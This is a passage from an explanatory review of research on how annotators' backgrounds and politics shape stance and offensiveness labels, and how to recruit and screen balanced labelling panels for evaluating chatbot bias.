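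The paper also uses NewsLean, an older dataset of American news articles, in which the roles were reversed. Two people with postgraduate degrees in relevant subjects, such as political science, rated each article from very left to very right, and an undergraduate settled their disagreements. Although the undergraduate was less qualified, they had no earlier label to defend.

A third labeller has a lot of influence when the first two often disagree. In the study by Lia and colleagues, two students agreed on 73.5% of the 200 articles, which left 53 for a third student to decide. Most of these disagreements were about whether an article was neutral or took a side. The third student settled them after discussing the articles and rechecking the political affiliations of the outlets that published them.

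Lia and colleagues then used the labels to test 28 language models. The prompts contained the article but not the outlet's name, so the models lacked information that the third student had used.

Letting the senior annotator settle disagreements is reasonable when there is a right answer and experience helps to find it. A less experienced annotator might not know that a party's call for "fiscal responsibility" usually means spending cuts. Deferring to seniority is much harder to justify when the label is supposed to record how ordinary readers understand a text. Researchers can publish both annotators' original labels so that others can score the classifier against the junior annotator's labels and see how much the result depends on who settled the disagreements.

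### Experts and crowds on the same texts

A few studies have had different kinds of annotators label the same political texts. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2016), the political scientist Kenneth Benoit and his colleagues had experts and crowd workers label sentences from 18 British election manifestos. The annotators decided whether each sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither, and placed the policy sentences on a five-point scale. The parties' positions were much the same whether calculated from the experts' labels or the crowd's.

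This is good evidence that crowd workers can replace experts in estimating the political position of a whole manifesto. It is weaker evidence that they label single sentences correctly, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out over a long document. A stance classifier learns from the individual labels, including the wrong ones.

*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) uses a task with a known answer. Annotators read 500 tweets by US senators from the two months before the 2020 election and guessed whether the author was a Democrat or a Republican. Half the tweets came from each party. Two political science researchers labelled all of them, and ten Mechanical Turk workers labelled each one.

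The researchers were more accurate than most individual workers but less accurate than the ten workers' most common answer. GPT-4, which was then new, did better than both groups. Some tweets required a good deal of background knowledge. One described "a friend, a neighbor, a mom" who might soon serve on the highest court, probably Amy Coney Barrett, whom Trump had nominated to the Supreme Court. Seven of the ten workers correctly guessed that a Republican had written it.

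Törnberg screened these crowd workers more strictly than is typical, because in a trial run without strict checks their average accuracy was no better than guessing. He admitted only workers in the United States with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification, put four questions with obvious answers into every batch of 50, and rejected work whose accuracy was not statistically better than chance. That last check requires knowing the right answers, which researchers labelling stance usually don't. The experts were also at a disadvantage, since neither specialised in American politics.

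Every group guessed "Democrat" too often. The sample had equal numbers of tweets from each party, so annotators with no tendency either way should mislabel about as many Democratic tweets as Republican ones. The experts and GPT-4 favoured "Democrat" to a similar degree, and the crowd workers favoured it significantly more. Törnberg does not explain why. The annotators' own politics may be the cause, or tweets without an obvious party message may tend to sound Democratic.

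If the senators' parties had been unknown, nobody could have detected this lean by comparing the groups' labels, because every group erred in the same direction. An ordinary stance dataset has no equivalent of party membership to check the labels against.

Hakimi and colleagues compared their crowd workers with a subject expert, who relabelled 120 of the German comments without seeing the workers' answers. The expert matched the workers' majority label on 106 of them, with a kappa of 0.73. They agreed on 96.3% of the comments that the workers had labelled unanimously and 71.8% of those on which the workers had been divided. The average kappa was 0.65 between the expert and an individual worker, and 0.47 between two workers.

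The expert was also about as strict overall, labelling 36 comments as hostile compared with the majority's 38. So on this task, six screened workers together produced nearly the same labels as one expert, though a different expert might have agreed with them less.

### How many crowd workers replace one expert

Winter, Hughes and Sanders (2019), in *Online Coders, Open Codebooks*, measured how much researchers gain by averaging the labels of several crowd workers. The workers watched American campaign advertisements and recorded features such as emotional appeals and the favoured candidate's ideology. About 200 of the advertisements had labels from at least 18 workers each. For each of these, Winter and colleagues averaged the labels of up to eight randomly chosen workers and compared the result with the remaining workers' average.

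Using two workers instead of one reduced the typical error by more than 20%. A third worker reduced it by another 10% and a fourth by 6.5%, after which the gains became small. The suggested number is four or five workers.

The "error" here is the distance from the average of other workers in the same pool. It measures how quickly a small crowd comes to resemble a large one, which is not quite the same as being right. A simple formula separates the two. Let *b* be an error that all annotators share, *s* the typical size of their individual errors, and *n* the number of annotators. If the individual errors are independent and average out to zero, the average label has

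Expected squared error = b² + s² / n

Suppose labels run from −1 to 1, the shared error *b* is 0.2 and the individual errors *s* are typically 0.6. The averaged label is then typically off by 0.63 with one annotator, 0.33 with five and 0.21 with a hundred. Adding more annotators from the same pool cannot bring this below 0.2, and comparing their labels reveals *s* but not *b*. The same applies to experts. Adding a second political scientist reduces the effect of individual errors, but only someone with a different outlook can expose an error both political scientists share.

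### What a job title leaves open

An annotator's occupation is a rough proxy for at least three things that could change a label: political knowledge, familiarity with the source of the text, and an outlook shared with the other annotators. These do not always go together.

Crowd workers can have the **political knowledge** that researchers may expect only of experts and students. Those hired by Winter and colleagues knew more about politics than the average American. Their median score on a standard knowledge test was 0.875 out of 1, and about three quarters of them had done similar labelling work before. They may have known more about American politics than many graduate students in data science. It is also unclear how much knowledge matters once annotators have the basics, since the experiment by van der Velden and colleagues found no consistent effect.

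**Familiarity with the source** is more specific than knowledge of politics, since someone can know a lot about politics and nothing about a certain newspaper or TikTok account. The Bangladeshi students followed the national media closely, which would have helped them notice a slant that an outsider would miss. It also gave them expectations about what each outlet would publish. Authors who label their own data also know the study's aim and may know which chatbot wrote an answer.

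**A shared outlook** makes annotators resolve unclear cases in the same direction. People who studied the same subject and work in the same department may have similar ideas about what counts as moderate or extreme. Lia and colleagues chose students from different academic fields to bring in several perspectives. Their knowledge may have varied, but three graduate students could still have similar politics.

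Crowd workers can share an outlook too. Of the workers hired by Winter and colleagues, 45% identified as Democrats and 20% as Republicans, and they were younger, poorer and more often white than the American public. A crowdsourced dataset may also consist mainly of a few dozen people's judgements. In the same study, 526 people labelled at least one advertisement, but 75 of them labelled 80% of the 27,335 ads, and one person labelled 1,159.

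Screening can make a crowd more uniform still. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight workers and excluded two. One had failed the attention checks. The other had passed them but agreed too little with the remaining workers about which comments were negative, with an average kappa of 0.13. This worker may have misunderstood the task, but the same rule would remove a careful person with an unusual point of view, and removing either raises the agreement figure.

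### When a small expert team makes sense

The best reason to use a small expert team is that its members can apply a complicated codebook consistently. They can discuss difficult cases, correct the codebook and relabel earlier texts, which is hard to arrange with hundreds of crowd workers. The expert in the German study applied the codebook's central distinction, noting that some comments took a restrictive position on immigration without degrading immigrants. In *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled attitudes in interview passages and explained each label in writing, which few researchers would expect of crowd workers paid a few cents per text.

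Another reason is the length of the documents. The master's student spent between six and seven minutes labelling each one on eight issues. Crowd workers are better suited to short texts, such as a TikTok comment of a dozen words.

Crowd workers' labels can also be made more consistent without using experts. In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked ten workers whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.175. They then split the question in two, asking a new group first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement was much higher, with an alpha of 0.49 on the first 200 comments. The new group were also crowd workers, but they had passed a qualification test, so the better question may not explain the whole improvement.

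Long practice may not help much either. Winter and colleagues checked whether workers improved as they labelled more advertisements, comparing the workers' ideology ratings with the candidates' voting records in Congress. The ratings did not become noticeably more accurate, and the workers became slightly less reliable at recording economic appeals and personal traits after about 100 advertisements.

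The main argument against small teams is that their results depend heavily on who is in them. In one phase, all six of the retained German workers labelled the same 200 comments. The strictest found 68 of them hostile to immigrants, and the most lenient found 31. Kappa for the 15 pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.74. If the researchers had hired only two of the six, they might have reported poor or good agreement, depending on which two they hired. Nothing suggests that pairs of academics avoid this problem, and a paper with only two annotators cannot show how a third would have labelled the texts.

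Labelling by a small team of authors is also difficult to replicate. Another group can check crowdsourced labels by giving the same instructions to new workers, but it cannot reproduce the private discussions and unwritten rules behind the authors' labels. If only the people who wrote a codebook can apply it consistently, the codebook is probably incomplete.

A small team is therefore safest with literal labels and a detailed codebook, but someone outside the project should still label a sample.

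None of these comparisons isolates the effect of occupation. Törnberg's experts and crowd workers differed in number and screening, and probably in nationality, age and politics. The German study had only one expert, and its six workers had four kinds of employment status, so the groups were too small to compare. A better test would be to recruit political scientists, students and people outside universities with a similar mix of political views, give them the same texts, instructions and context, and train a separate classifier on each group's labels. If the classifiers' bias scores differed, occupation would have an effect beyond that of the politics that tend to come with it.

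## How annotators' politics, gender, age and race change the labels

Researchers have often tested whether annotators' backgrounds change how they label offensive language, but have seldom tested this for political stance. The stance studies provide reasonable evidence on party, some on gender, very little on age and almost none on race, so the best evidence on age and race comes from other labelling tasks.

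### Party and gender in labels on global warming

Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, recruited 398 American crowd workers to label 2,050 sentences from news articles. The workers decided whether each sentence agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the statement "Climate change/global warming is a serious concern". Each worker labelled 30 to 50 sentences, and each sentence received eight labels.

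Simply counting how often Republicans and other annotators chose "agree" could mislead, because the two groups may have seen different sentences and a few unusual people could dominate a group. Luo and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical model, which estimates the effects of the sentence, the individual annotator and the annotator's traits together. For each label, the model adds two numbers:

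η = q + w

Here q is how strongly the sentence leans towards "agree", and w is how strongly the annotator does. Two cut-offs, c₁ and c₂, turn the sum into a probability for each label:

P(disagree) = 1 − g(η − c₁)

P(neutral) = g(η − c₁) − g(η − c₂)

P(agree) = g(η − c₂)

The function g converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's upper level concerns where w comes from. It assumes that the leanings of annotators with the same traits follow a normal distribution:

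w ~ Normal(βX, σ²)

X records the annotator's traits, such as being a Republican, and β is the average effect of each trait on the leaning. The spread σ allows annotators with the same traits to differ. If one Republican answers "agree" to nearly everything, the pattern can be attributed to that person's habit. Without σ, that person's 40 answers would count as 40 separate pieces of evidence about Republicans.

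Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as non-Republicans to label a typical sentence "agree". If other annotators chose "agree" 400 times out of 1,000, Republicans would choose it about 420 times. The estimate had a standard deviation of 0.016, which gives a plausible range of roughly 1.02 to 1.08. Democrats were 0.96 times as likely as other annotators to choose "agree", but this ratio moved closer to 1, to 0.98, once the model also included gender and being a Republican.

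Luo and colleagues had predicted the direction of this difference, even though Republicans are on average more sceptical about global warming. Annotators more easily see an opinion in a text when it opposes their own, so a sceptic is more likely to think that a sentence exaggerates the threat, and to label it as saying that global warming is serious.

Women were 1.04 times as likely as other annotators to choose "agree", with a standard deviation of 0.011, and adding party to the model did not change the figure. Luo and colleagues had not expected this result and advise caution because women made up only 37% of the sample. But the sample included about 150 women and only about 85 Republicans, so sample size is no more of a problem for the gender estimate than for the party estimate. Better reasons for caution are that the gender estimate comes from a single topic and that nobody has a good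 explanation for it.

Krippendorff's alpha for the labels ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 over five rounds, and most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as "agree" and "neutral". Party therefore seems to affect where annotators draw the line between neighbouring labels more than which side they think a text is on.

A much larger survey about chatbots fits this pattern. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the political slant of answers from 24 language models. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, but Republicans perceived a stronger slant. Respondents were judging slant, not stance on a stated target. Still, if researchers used such judgements to score a chatbot,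 a Republican panel and a Democratic panel would often agree on the direction of its lean but disagree on the size.

### How left, right and centre annotators read the same posts

In *What Sounds "Right" to Me?*, Shen and Rosé (2021) studied the related question of how people guess an author's ideology. They showed American crowd workers pairs of Reddit posts about the same politician, party or idea, one by a user of left-wing forums and one by a user of right-wing forums. They asked which author was more likely to be left-leaning or, in other cases, right-leaning. After excluding 22 people who had failed too many easy questions, they had 158 annotators and 630 pairs.

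They also tested how well a ranking model built on BERT, an early language model, predicted each group's majority answer. Since every question had two options, guessing would score about 50.

| Annotators | Number | Krippendorff's alpha | F1 of the model, all 630 pairs | F1, 459 pairs with high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 89 | 0.43 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| Right | 43 | 0.37 | 53.4 | 56.5 |
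| Centre | 26 | 0.33 | 52.6 | 60.3 |
| All | 158 | 0.39 | 56.8 | 58.6 |

Alpha for the whole panel was 0.73 on the easy questions, so the workers could do the task when the posts gave clear signs. On the harder pairs, even people with similar politics often disagreed. Alpha was lower within the right and centre groups than across the whole panel.

Shen and Rosé compared how often each group's majority answer matched the forum-based label, and the difference between any two groups in the same category was statistically significant. Left and right annotators gave different majority answers more often than any other pair of groups. They differed most often on people and ideas closely tied to one party, such as Joe Biden, Nancy Pelosi and conservatism.

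Annotators were also reluctant to attribute abuse to their own side. Right-leaning annotators, for example, were less likely than liberal ones to think that a post calling Biden a "pedophile" came from someone on the right. Shen and Rosé suggest that people want their own side to look respectable. A panel drawn from only one side could therefore attribute too much of a forum's abuse to the other.

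The model's F1 score was highest for left-leaning annotators, probably in part because there were more of them. Each annotator labelled 18 pairs, so a pair had on average about 2.5 answers from the left, 1.2 from the right and 0.7 from the centre. The "majority answer" of the right or the centre was therefore often one person's answer, which is harder to predict than a real majority. On the pairs with high agreement, the centre's score rose above the right's although the centre had fewer annotators, so group size may not explain the whole pattern. Differences of a few points on 459 pairs could also be due to chance.

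Shen and Rosé suggest that people who know Reddit perceive ideology more consistently. Reddit users did have a higher alpha than non-users (0.39 against 0.36). But among Reddit users, alpha was higher for those unfamiliar with its political forums (0.43) than for those who knew them (0.39), which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

*Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, found a similar political divide. Annotators labelled whether comments were positive or negative towards the LGBTQ+ community, and Democrats and independents agreed more with each other than either group did with Republicans. Agreement between LGBTQ+ annotators and others (Cohen's kappa of 0.45) was lower than between Democrats and independents, but higher than between Republicans and either group. Classifiers also did worse on the Republicans' labels than on those of the other two groups.

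### Little direct evidence on age, and less on race

According to the appendix to the global warming study, annotators over 34 were 0.98 times as likely as younger ones to choose "agree" over "neutral", and controlling for party, gender and education did not change the figure. This effect is less than half the size of the Republican effect, and Luo and colleagues do not single it out as a finding. The figure for a college degree was 1.0, meaning no difference.

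A single age cut-off at 34 puts people of 35 and 80 in one group, so it would miss a difference between the middle-aged and the old. The study suggests that age made little difference for these sentences, but it can't show whether retired people would label stance differently from graduate students.

Luo and colleagues did not collect race. Shen and Rosé's survey covered politics, news and Reddit use, so it offers no estimate for race or age. It is reasonable to guess that a stance dataset would have different labels with more Black or Asian annotators, but this is not a known result.

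*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) fills some of the gap. In the study, 5,575 American adults rated their attitudes to political images on a seven-point scale, giving about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 images. To test whether groups differed consistently, Sirotkina randomly split each group in half, calculated the difference between the groups for every image in each half, and correlated the two sets of differences. A correlation of 1 would mean that both halves showed the same pattern.

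The correlation was 0.74 for party, 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. It was therefore fairly predictable which images would divide Democrats from Republicans, while the gaps by age and gender were mostly noise. Small groups may explain some of the noise in the age gaps, because an image might have only seven to ten ratings from each age group. They are a less likely explanation for gender, since a typical image had about 65 ratings.

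The gender gaps also changed direction with the topic. Women gave the higher average rating to 76% of the images about guns, while men gave the higher average rating to 78% of those about LGBTQ+ rights. If stance labels follow the same pattern, the gender effect for global warming may not apply to other issues, and a study that averages over many topics could find no gender effect even though women and men differ on each one. Sirotkina also describes a study by Webb Williams and colleagues in which conclusions about protest images depended on whether the labelers were Democrats or Republicans, and men or women.

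Groups of annotators should differ more when they rate their own attitudes than when they label stance. An annotator can dislike a picture of a border wall and still recognise that the picture supports tighter borders.

### What offensive-language studies found

Researchers have much more data on offensive language. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 Americans rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Prolific matched the annotators to the US population by sex, age and race.

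Black annotators gave ratings 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators did, and White annotators gave ratings 0.10 points lower, a gap of almost 0.3 points between Black and White annotators. Ratings from people aged 60 to 64 were 0.31 points higher than those from the youngest adults, and ratings from people aged 25 to 29 were 0.19 points lower. Women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly.

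These figures probably overstate the effect of annotators' background on an ordinary selection of comments. Pei and Jurgens expected background to matter most in borderline cases, so they chose more comments of middling offensiveness.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their results with the comments' original offensiveness scores. White annotators' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' at about 0.4. They infer that the original annotators were probably mostly White. That may be true, but each comment had about nine ratings, and in a sample matched to the US population most of those ratings would come from White people. An average of several ratings is more stable than one or two ratings, so White annotators' averages would probably correlate better with the original scores whoever the original annotators were.

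Politics also affects ratings of offensive language, but the direction depends on the text. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) studied toxicity, meaning how rude or harmful a comment is. According to *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), it found that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated texts in African American English as more toxic. An average over both kinds of text could easily show no political difference.

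Pei and Jurgens cite that study as finding significant race and gender differences, but Maurer and colleagues list it among the studies that did not find such differences. Sirotkina cites Goyal and colleagues (2022) as further evidence that annotators' characteristics affect toxicity ratings.

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), left-leaning workers labelled fewer tweets as misogynistic hate speech than right-leaning workers did, averaging 29% against 42% in one phase and 45% against 68% in another. The workers' gender made no significant difference to their accuracy.

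### How far those results apply to stance

We can't assume these effects are the same size for political stance. An offensiveness rating records the annotator's own reaction, so their experience of racism or sexism is directly relevant. Stance is usually different, because two people can disagree about how offensive a tirade against immigrants is and still agree that it opposes immigration.

The directions of these effects don't carry over to stance labels either. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may give higher offensiveness ratings because they are less used to swearing on Reddit, but we can infer little from that about whether they would label a hedged answer about taxes "agree" or "neutral".

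Two mechanisms could plausibly apply to both tasks. First, an annotator who doesn't know a piece of slang or a dialect may miss a joke and label the opposite stance. Second, annotators may be sensitive to particular topics. Maurer and colleagues describe earlier work in which the effect of an annotator's race depended on racial slurs and on topics such as police brutality. Race probably affects how people read vague statements about policing, but is much less likely to affect how they read vague statements about interest rates. No study has properly tested either mechanism on stance labels by race or age.

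An annotator's traits may affect some labels and not others, even on the same set of comments. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), annotators' political party made a significant difference to the label for a comment's subject, but not to the labels for vaccination or regret.

### Individual differences can look like group differences

Maurer and colleagues reanalysed POPQUORN and found that its evidence for group differences was much weaker than it had seemed. Pei and Jurgens's model accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others. The 13,036 ratings came from only 262 people, who each rated about 50 comments. If a few Black annotators happened to be strict about everything, all their ratings would count as evidence about Black annotators in general.

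Maurer and colleagues reran the analysis with a *random intercept* for each annotator, a number that represents how high or low that person's ratings usually are, like w in the global warming model. The differences between groups hardly changed, but their standard errors more than tripled, and none of the differences remained statistically significant.

| Comparison | Difference in rating | Standard error without annotator intercepts | Standard error with them |
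|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Hispanic and Asian annotators | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Women and men | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Ages 30–34 and over 65 | −0.28 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Black annotators' ratings were still higher by about the same amount. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but the result does not show that the groups are the same. To estimate the difference well, researchers would need more annotators, not more ratings from the same ones.

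The growth in the standard errors also gives a rough idea of how much individuals differ. If each person gives *m* ratings, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from stable differences between people, then ignoring those differences makes the variance of a group estimate too small by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6, so the variances grew by a factor of about 12.7. With 50 ratings per person, this implies a ρ of about 0.24. This means that after the model accounts for differences between comments, nearly a quarter of the remaining variance comes from some people being consistently stricter than others, regardless of their group.

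Maurer and colleagues also fitted larger models to four datasets of offensive or hateful language, using hundreds of text features and many annotator traits. These models shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero, so they can miss weak ones. In POPQUORN and a hate speech dataset of 17,693 ratings, no annotator trait had an effect on its own that remained after this shrinkage.

Some combinations of factors did affect the ratings. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In the hate speech dataset, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. A study that tested age and politics separately would have missed this difference.

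Many of these combinations may not be stable. Maurer and colleagues split a third dataset's annotators into two random halves with similar backgrounds, and only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. For another dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether annotators thought a comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. Those questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that they explain little about why annotators' labels differ.

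### What 34 annotators can support

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, tested how annotators' traits affected the labels they gave to posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Three of their 34 crowd workers labelled each of the 1,000 posts as containing conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire, or none of these. The labels do not record stance, but deciding whether a claim about a stolen election is speculation involves politics.

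Wang and colleagues measured each link with *Cramér's V*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. For a yes-or-no label it is

V = √(χ² / n)

Here n is the number of judgements, about 3,000, and χ² measures how far the groups' answers differ from what we would expect if all groups chose the label equally often.

The strongest link was between ideology and "speculation", with a V of 0.27. V was 0.17 for party and "speculation", and only 0.06 and 0.07 for the links between politics and "conspiracy". The square of V is the share of the variation in a yes-or-no label that the groups account for, so ideology accounted for about 7% of the variation in "speculation" and less than half a percent in "conspiracy".

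Centrists used the label "speculation" most, so its use did not steadily rise or fall from left to right. Annotators further to the right used "hate speech" more often, as in the study of misogynistic tweets, but the correlation was only about 0.14.

The panel had three Republicans. Five people called themselves conservative and one chose "very conservative", so the results for the "very conservative" group reflect only one person's labelling. The tests also treated the roughly 3,000 judgements as independent, although each worker made about 88 of them.

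By the formula above, with 88 judgements per person and the value of 0.24 from POPQUORN, χ² would be about 22 times too large. Dividing by 22 reduces the χ² for ideology and "speculation" from 222 to about 10, just above the usual significance threshold of 9.5. The next strongest links, between ideology and "hate speech" and between party and "speculation", would no longer be significant. This is only an illustration, because the true value for this task could be lower or higher than 0.24.

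The study is reasonable evidence that these 34 people used "speculation" differently, and it gives researchers a hypothesis about ideology to test. It cannot provide a usable estimate of how Republicans in general would label the posts.

### A larger study that found almost no effect of politics

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, provide some of the best evidence that annotators' politics may matter little. They had 354 Americans rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale, using randomly assigned definitions. They used a statistical test designed to show that an effect is small, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. The effect of political orientation was within 0.10 points of zero for all four kinds of bias.

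The definition of bias affected the ratings more. For biased language, average ratings differed by up to 0.84 points depending on whether the definition concerned loaded words, grammar that hides responsibility, or demeaning labels. For political bias, the largest difference between definitions was 0.19 points. A research team concerned about its annotators' politics should therefore also check the definitions in its codebook.

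Politics may still have made a difference. Wessel and colleagues recorded political orientation on a scale from 0 to 7 but do not specify whether the limit of 0.10 applies to one step or to the whole scale. If it applies to one step, very liberal and very conservative annotators could differ by up to 0.7 points.

The result is also an average over articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, and the ratings recorded how biased an article was but not the direction of the bias. If conservatives rated left-wing articles as more biased than right-wing ones, and liberals did the opposite, the overall effect of annotators' political orientation would be close to zero even though politics affected most of the ratings.

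### Why a small average can matter

An average effect is small when annotators agree on most texts, even if they label the others quite differently. In the global warming study, the sentences with the most disagreement included "The global warming debate is over" and "Global warming would open stretches of the Arctic Ocean to shipping and drilling", which each received all three labels. The first could come from an activist who thinks the science is settled or a sceptic who thinks the alarm has been discredited, and annotators had no context to tell which.

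The hierarchical model itself implies that a given leaning matters most near a cut-off. If *p* is the probability of "agree" and the annotator's leaning increases by a small amount *d*, the probability rises by about

p(1 − p)d

An annotator's politics can hardly change the label of a sentence that seems obvious to everyone. A political leaning that raises the probability of a label from 40% to 42% would raise a probability of 98% by less than 0.2 percentage points.

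The effect could be even more concentrated than this if an annotator's leaning varies with the text. The model of Luo and colleagues cannot detect such variation because it gives each annotator one leaning for all sentences. For example, if party changed the share of "agree" labels by two percentage points on average, but only a tenth of the texts were ambiguous and the labels on the rest did not change, the shift on the ambiguous texts would be 20 points.

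Majority voting can widen the gap between political groups' labels. Suppose 45% of one group and 65% of another would label an ambiguous text "agree". A majority of five randomly chosen members would choose "agree" 41% of the time in the first group and 76% of the time in the second. The 20-point difference between individual labels becomes a 35-point difference between final labels.

Annotators' politics probably affect labels more on ambiguous texts, but how much more is uncertain, and the evidence for large effects there is weak. Shen and Rosé found that left and right annotators differed most over prominent partisan figures, and the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues suggests that annotators' traits matter more for certain kinds of offensive text than for others. Wessel and colleagues found that changing the definition affected borderline articles more than clear ones for three of the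 four kinds of bias, but this is an effect of the definition, not of the annotators' politics. Van der Velden and colleagues found only small effects of political distance on vague sentences, and in opposite directions in the two countries they studied.

If the effects of annotators' politics are concentrated in ambiguous answers, they can distort a comparison between chatbots, because some chatbots hedge more than others. Faulborn and colleagues' bias score is half the difference between the biases on right-wing and left-wing statements. Suppose a panel's shared leaning changes the labels of one in five ambiguous answers, from "neutral" to "agree" on left-wing statements and from "agree" to "neutral" on right-wing ones.

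The score would move 0.01 to the left for a chatbot that gave ambiguous answers to 5% of the statements on each side, and 0.08 for one that gave ambiguous answers to 40% of them. If both chatbots had the same true score, the one that hedged more would appear 0.07 further left, even though the panel had labelled every clear answer correctly.

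## Recruiting a more varied panel

Researchers can make a shared leaning less likely by recruiting annotators who differ in politics, age and occupation. They first have to decide whom the panel should represent, because that determines which differences matter.

### Whom the panel should stand for

Survey researchers define a population, such as all American adults, before they draw a sample from it. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, point out that people who collect labels rarely do this. They also ask what the target population for labelling is.

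A panel that labels stance has to resemble a particular audience only if the labels record how readers interpret the text. For example, a study of how American voters understand a chatbot's answers needs a panel that resembles American voters rather than the chatbot's users, who are a different and probably younger population.

A panel can vary in culture, age or occupation while most of its members have similar educations. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), ten people labelled news articles as socialist, neutral or capitalist. The researchers chose them for a balance of cultures and age groups, but all ten were postgraduate researchers in computer science or a related subject. Markiewicz et al. (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, recruited a broader range of occupations to label attempts at social influence: five each of educators, psychologists, communication experts,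 adolescents and parents of adolescents. Even so, 19 of the 25 had completed higher education.

### Choosing traits and setting quotas

Nobody can balance a panel on every trait. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends choosing traits that are likely to correlate with people's answers to the particular task. For stance, that usually means starting with political leaning, which has the best evidence behind it. Race would be a sensible addition for texts about policing, and age for texts about pensions.

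Party can be too crude a measure of politics. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate chatbot answers on 20 issues, and grouped the raters by their position on each issue. Those positions varied most along a liberal–conservative line, but a second, separate pattern accounted for almost as much variation. For a dataset only about immigration, researchers could therefore recruit people who want more immigration and people who want less. Party is more practical when the texts cover many topics.

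Researchers then set *quotas*, which reserve a number of places for each group. Suppose a panel of 80 has separate quotas for party and age, with places for 40 Democrats and 40 Republicans, and for 40 people under 45 and 40 who are older. Forty young Democrats and 40 older Republicans would fill every quota, but nobody could tell whether a difference in their labels came from party or age. Reserving 20 places for each of the four combinations of party and age avoids this problem.

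Quotas that combine several traits quickly become unmanageable. Three parties, three age bands and two genders make 18 combinations, and filling each with 20 people would take 360 annotators. A more realistic approach is to combine only the two traits that matter most and check that the panel isn't badly lopsided on the others.

Groups of equal size are best for comparing Democrats with Republicans. To estimate how the whole public would label the texts, researchers should recruit each group in proportion to its share of the population or weight the labels afterwards.

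### Who is available

Eckman and colleagues say crowd workers are younger and more educated than the general public, have lower incomes, and spend more time at home and alone. Stray and colleagues found too many liberals in their pilot studies on Prolific, so they set quotas of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. The liberal and moderate places filled within a few days. To find enough conservatives, they reopened the study to conservatives only and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00.

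This worked, but many conservatives took part later than the liberals and were paid more. In a labelling study, a news event between the two dates could change how one group read the texts. Opening places for every group at the same pace would avoid this, although recruitment would take longer. The political quotas left other imbalances, as most participants were women and half were between 29 and 49.

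Each additional requirement reduces the number of eligible people. Prolific had about 102,000 active workers in the United States in 2026, but only about 12,800 in Canada. If 8% of the Canadians were over 60 and a quarter of those were conservative, a study could draw on about 250 older conservatives. Researchers often also require a long record of approved work, which favours people who take part in studies almost as a job. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) admitted only people with more than 500 approved submissions, and later raised the minimum to 2,000.

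People who fill a quota may not be typical of their group. A retired conservative who does online studies every day, for example, may differ from one who never would. Recruiting outside study platforms can introduce a different slant. The Icelandic project *Hotter and Colder* (2025) found most of its 170 annotators through Facebook groups, using advertisements about the benefits of detecting hate speech, which probably appeal most to people who already worry about it. A neutral advertisement would describe only the task and the pay.

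The profiles that platforms use to fill quotas can be wrong. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that they are mainly self-reported, and it checked participants' jobs and experience again in its own questionnaire. Panel organisers should likewise recheck annotators' politics and occupation, preferably after the labelling, so the questions don't remind annotators of their party before they start.

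### Screening without removing a viewpoint

Researchers need to exclude people who don't read the texts or can't follow the codebook. A fair question for screening them has an answer that people on both sides would accept. Asking for the stance of "The government should reduce immigration" tests whether someone can recognise an explicit position, whereas asking about "Many immigrants are crossing our borders" would select people who read it as the researchers do.

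Knowledge requirements can narrow a panel too. Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025), in *Misleading through Inconsistency*, recruited people to judge whether pairs of political statements were inconsistent. Applicants practised on examples with explanations and then had to answer at least two of four comprehension questions correctly, which seems a reasonable test. But applicants also needed a university degree. The final panel of 11 was fairly varied politically, with five on the left, three moderates and three who leaned right. Eight members were under 35, and nobody described themselves as fully right-wing.

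Requiring a minimum level of agreement with other annotators is riskier. *POLAR* (2025), a dataset about online polarisation, kept only crowd annotators with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.8. This rule, like the one Hakimi and colleagues used, can remove careful annotators along with careless ones.

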